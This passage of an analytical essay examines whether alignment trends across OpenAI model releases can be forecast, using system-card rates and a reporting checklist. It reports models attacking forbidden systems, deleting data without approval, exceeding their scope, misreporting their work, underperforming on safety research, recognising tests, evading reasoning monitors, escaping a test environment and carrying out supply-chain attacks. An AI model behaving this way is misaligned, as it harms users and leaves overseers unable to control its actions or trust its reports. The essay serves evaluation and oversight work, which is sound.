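OpenAI's releases in late 2026 show how a forecast for a single step can fail. On September 3, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports this with a range of tests that included both models:

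| Behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits system planted as a temptation | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a restriction at work | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software, without a policy on asking for confirmation | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels (Apollo Research's test) | 36% of 100 runs | 0.17% of 10,000 runs |
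| Received a serious misbehavior flag in replayed coding tasks | 73 of 54,218 | 34 of 54,218 |

OpenAI built the test of workplace restrictions after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have trained on it. The result is strong evidence as a comparison of two models.

For the last row, the Codex simulation, OpenAI kept each conversation up to the final turn, had each model write a new final turn, and used another model to simulate any tool responses. A monitor then rated misbehavior from 0 to 4. Serious flags are ratings of 3 or above, given for actions such as deleting cloud data without approval.

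Suppose a forecaster had expected the same proportional fall in the next Astra model. Flags had dropped to 47% of their earlier number, so another such drop would leave about 16. If the counts vary by chance like other rare events, the variance of the forecast's logarithm is roughly

4/34 + 1/73 + 1/16 ≈ 0.19

Astra's count affects both the starting level and the estimated drop, which doubles its error and quadruples its variance. The last term allows for chance in the new model's count. The 95% range is about 7 to 38 flags, which includes 34, the count that would mean no improvement. This range is also too narrow, because it leaves out the scatter between models.

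In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. This behavior therefore got worse in one step and better in the next. With one improvement in two steps, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of improvement in the third.

On September 28, OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to act beyond its authorized scope without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on staying within scope and telling users what work it had done.

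Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model had also become better at avoiding "model laziness," which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. That trade-off may explain the decline, but OpenAI said it still had to investigate the cause.

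OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary that quotes the new system card, gives OpenAI's summary. The new Astra and its lighter companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) adds that both models were easier to talk out of their rules in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted when they refuse requests. The company was still investigating the omissions.

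OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Alignment scores mostly stayed level between the two models, so Barak's observation that capability and alignment improve together didn't hold here.

A forecast that the next Astra would misbehave less was therefore wrong for GPT-6.1 on scope and honest reporting, and mostly wrong for GPT-6.2. The released models alone show a large improvement followed by a plateau, because the model that got worse was cancelled. OpenAI deserves credit for announcing this. If it had quietly skipped a version number, outsiders would have had no reason to suspect a reversal.

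Only some of these results can go into one series:

| Models | Basis for comparison | What an analyst can use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Same tests and replayed tasks in one card | Direction and size |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra | Press accounts of OpenAI's internal tests, without rates | Direction only, for scope, honest reporting and laziness |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's comparison in the November card | Direction, and size wherever both models took the same version of a test |
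| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra | Cards from either side of a change in the tests | Nothing, unless OpenAI reran Sol |

On September 22, OpenAI noted in the Astra card that it had updated some of the tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October card, lists a test called Blocker Deception that wasn't in Astra's launch card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section with the same name, which presumably covers the omitted obstacles. To compare Astra with later models, an analyst should use the appendix or a later card rather than the launch figures.

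Model names can also be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol was the flagship before Astra, but GPT-6.2 Sol is the lighter model for everyday work, so a trend line through the models called Sol would mix the two tiers.

Even the comparison between Sol and GPT-6 Astra covered only the faults that OpenAI and its partners had thought to test for. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that OpenAI later found Astra did weaker work when a task was framed as safety research, a problem that hadn't appeared in Sol.

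### The case for short steps

The best defense of trend evidence is that developers don't have to forecast very far. They have to decide about the next model now, and if they ignore the trend, they have to rely on some other assumption, such as no change. Each release then provides a new score to correct the forecast. The plausible curves for the invented series gave nearly the same score for generation 5, though they were far apart by generation 8. Leike relies on a similar idea when he describes the path to an automated alignment researcher as "pretty continuous," which would let developers adapt their safeguards as they go.

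OpenAI's experience in the autumn partly supports this view. GPT-6.1 Astra turned out worse than its predecessor, tests detected the problem, and OpenAI canceled the release. The wrong forecast meant that users waited several weeks longer. But the argument holds only if steps stay small, tests stay valid, and developers can correct their errors.

Testing alignment once per release is a poor way to keep the capability steps between tests small, since some releases add far more capability than others. Leike himself expects that capabilities might improve much faster as AI takes over more of the research. A developer could instead commit to repeating its alignment tests after every few points of capability gained, including during training, whether or not it plans a release.

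Keeping tests valid may be harder. In the replayed coding tasks, 9.6% of Astra's runs contained reasoning that showed awareness of being evaluated, compared with 2.8% of Sol's. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags after excluding the tasks where either model did this, so the awareness Astra expressed doesn't explain its better result. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such awareness in 41% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its short evaluation weren't substantial evidence either way.

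Another problem is that the monitor detected misbehavior by reading the models' written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions to alter it in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. If Astra's misbehavior is harder to detect, the 34 flags undercount it. For the two models to have misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious misbehavior only 47% as often as Sol's. Weaker detection seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, since actions like deleting data are visible without the reasoning. Over several generations, though, the effect could be large. If the detection rate halved with each release, the number of flags would halve too, even if the models' behavior never changed.

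Correcting errors matters because the risk of failure accumulates over successive releases. If each release has a 95% chance of going well, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row go well is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That may be acceptable if a failure means a canceled launch, but not if it can't be undone.

Canceling a launch also can't prevent harm that happens during testing. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test in July and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Errors can also spread to later models when a misaligned model helps build them. In a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI warns that a model doing AI research could alter evaluation code or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. The developer would then be looking for these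 errors with tests that the model had compromised.

A developer that meets these conditions can reasonably use a trend to plan the tests and safeguards for its next model, but the trend isn't a reason to skip those tests. Ten successful short-range forecasts also don't justify a forecast ten steps ahead.

### Pessimistic trends

The same limits apply to worrying trends. The UK AI Security Institute put OpenAI's models in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people use. Financial Express reports rates of 0% for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

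A straight line through those three rates predicts 41% for the next model. The 95% prediction interval is plus or minus 157 percentage points, which covers every possible rate. Completing an attack also takes skill, so part of the rise may reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness.

The wording of the task also mattered. OpenAI reports that Astra misbehaved in this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute didn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. The result is a good reason to test the next model carefully, but it doesn't justify predicting that later models will attack in most runs.

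*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* argues that future Astra models will always recognize tests unless OpenAI changes course, because GPT-6.2 Astra recognized them more often than GPT-6 Astra did. That forecast rests on a single change between two models. Among Claude models, the same kind of measure rose, fell and rose again within five months.

A worrying trend can justify action on weaker evidence than a reassuring one, because an unnecessary delay usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous model. A developer can say this without overstating how certain the worrying forecast is. Bensinger reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment." He worded this warning well because he rejected an unsafe inference without predicting that alignment would get worse.

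### A reporting checklist

The best check on anyone's trend, hopeful or not, is a forecast published before the next scores exist. It should name the test, the model that will count, and what happens if the developer changes the test or cancels the release. In September 2026, a forecaster could have written:

> "There is a 60% probability that the next Astra model OpenAI finishes testing, released or not, will receive fewer than 34 serious flags on the same 54,218 tasks with the same monitor. If OpenAI changes the tasks or the monitor, this forecast counts only if OpenAI also reruns GPT-6 Astra with the same changes."

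Readers can score such a forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 50% scores 0.25, one who said 60% scores 0.36, and one who said 95% scores 0.90. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but scores become more informative as they accumulate.

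Anyone who publishes an alignment trend should report:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether it concerns measured scores, their cause, the next model or much more capable models |
| Scores | Each model's rate, number of runs and interval, with the test version and settings |
| Reruns | Which older models took the current version of the test |
| Gaps | Unreleased models, retired tests and results left out of the series |
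| Training | Known changes between models, and whether any training resembled the test |
| Axis | The horizontal measure, its edition and its error |
| Curves | Every curve tried, with its forecast |
| Interval | The 95% prediction interval, the number of models behind it and its assumptions |
| Distance | How far the forecast extends past the last model, compared with the range of the data |
| Test validity | How often models recognize the test, and how often monitors catch planted misbehavior |
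| Severe behaviors | A separate series for each one that would matter on its own |
| Refutation | A result that would lead the author to withdraw the claim |
| Registered forecast | A dated probability and range for the next model, published before its release, with rules for a changed test or a canceled launch |
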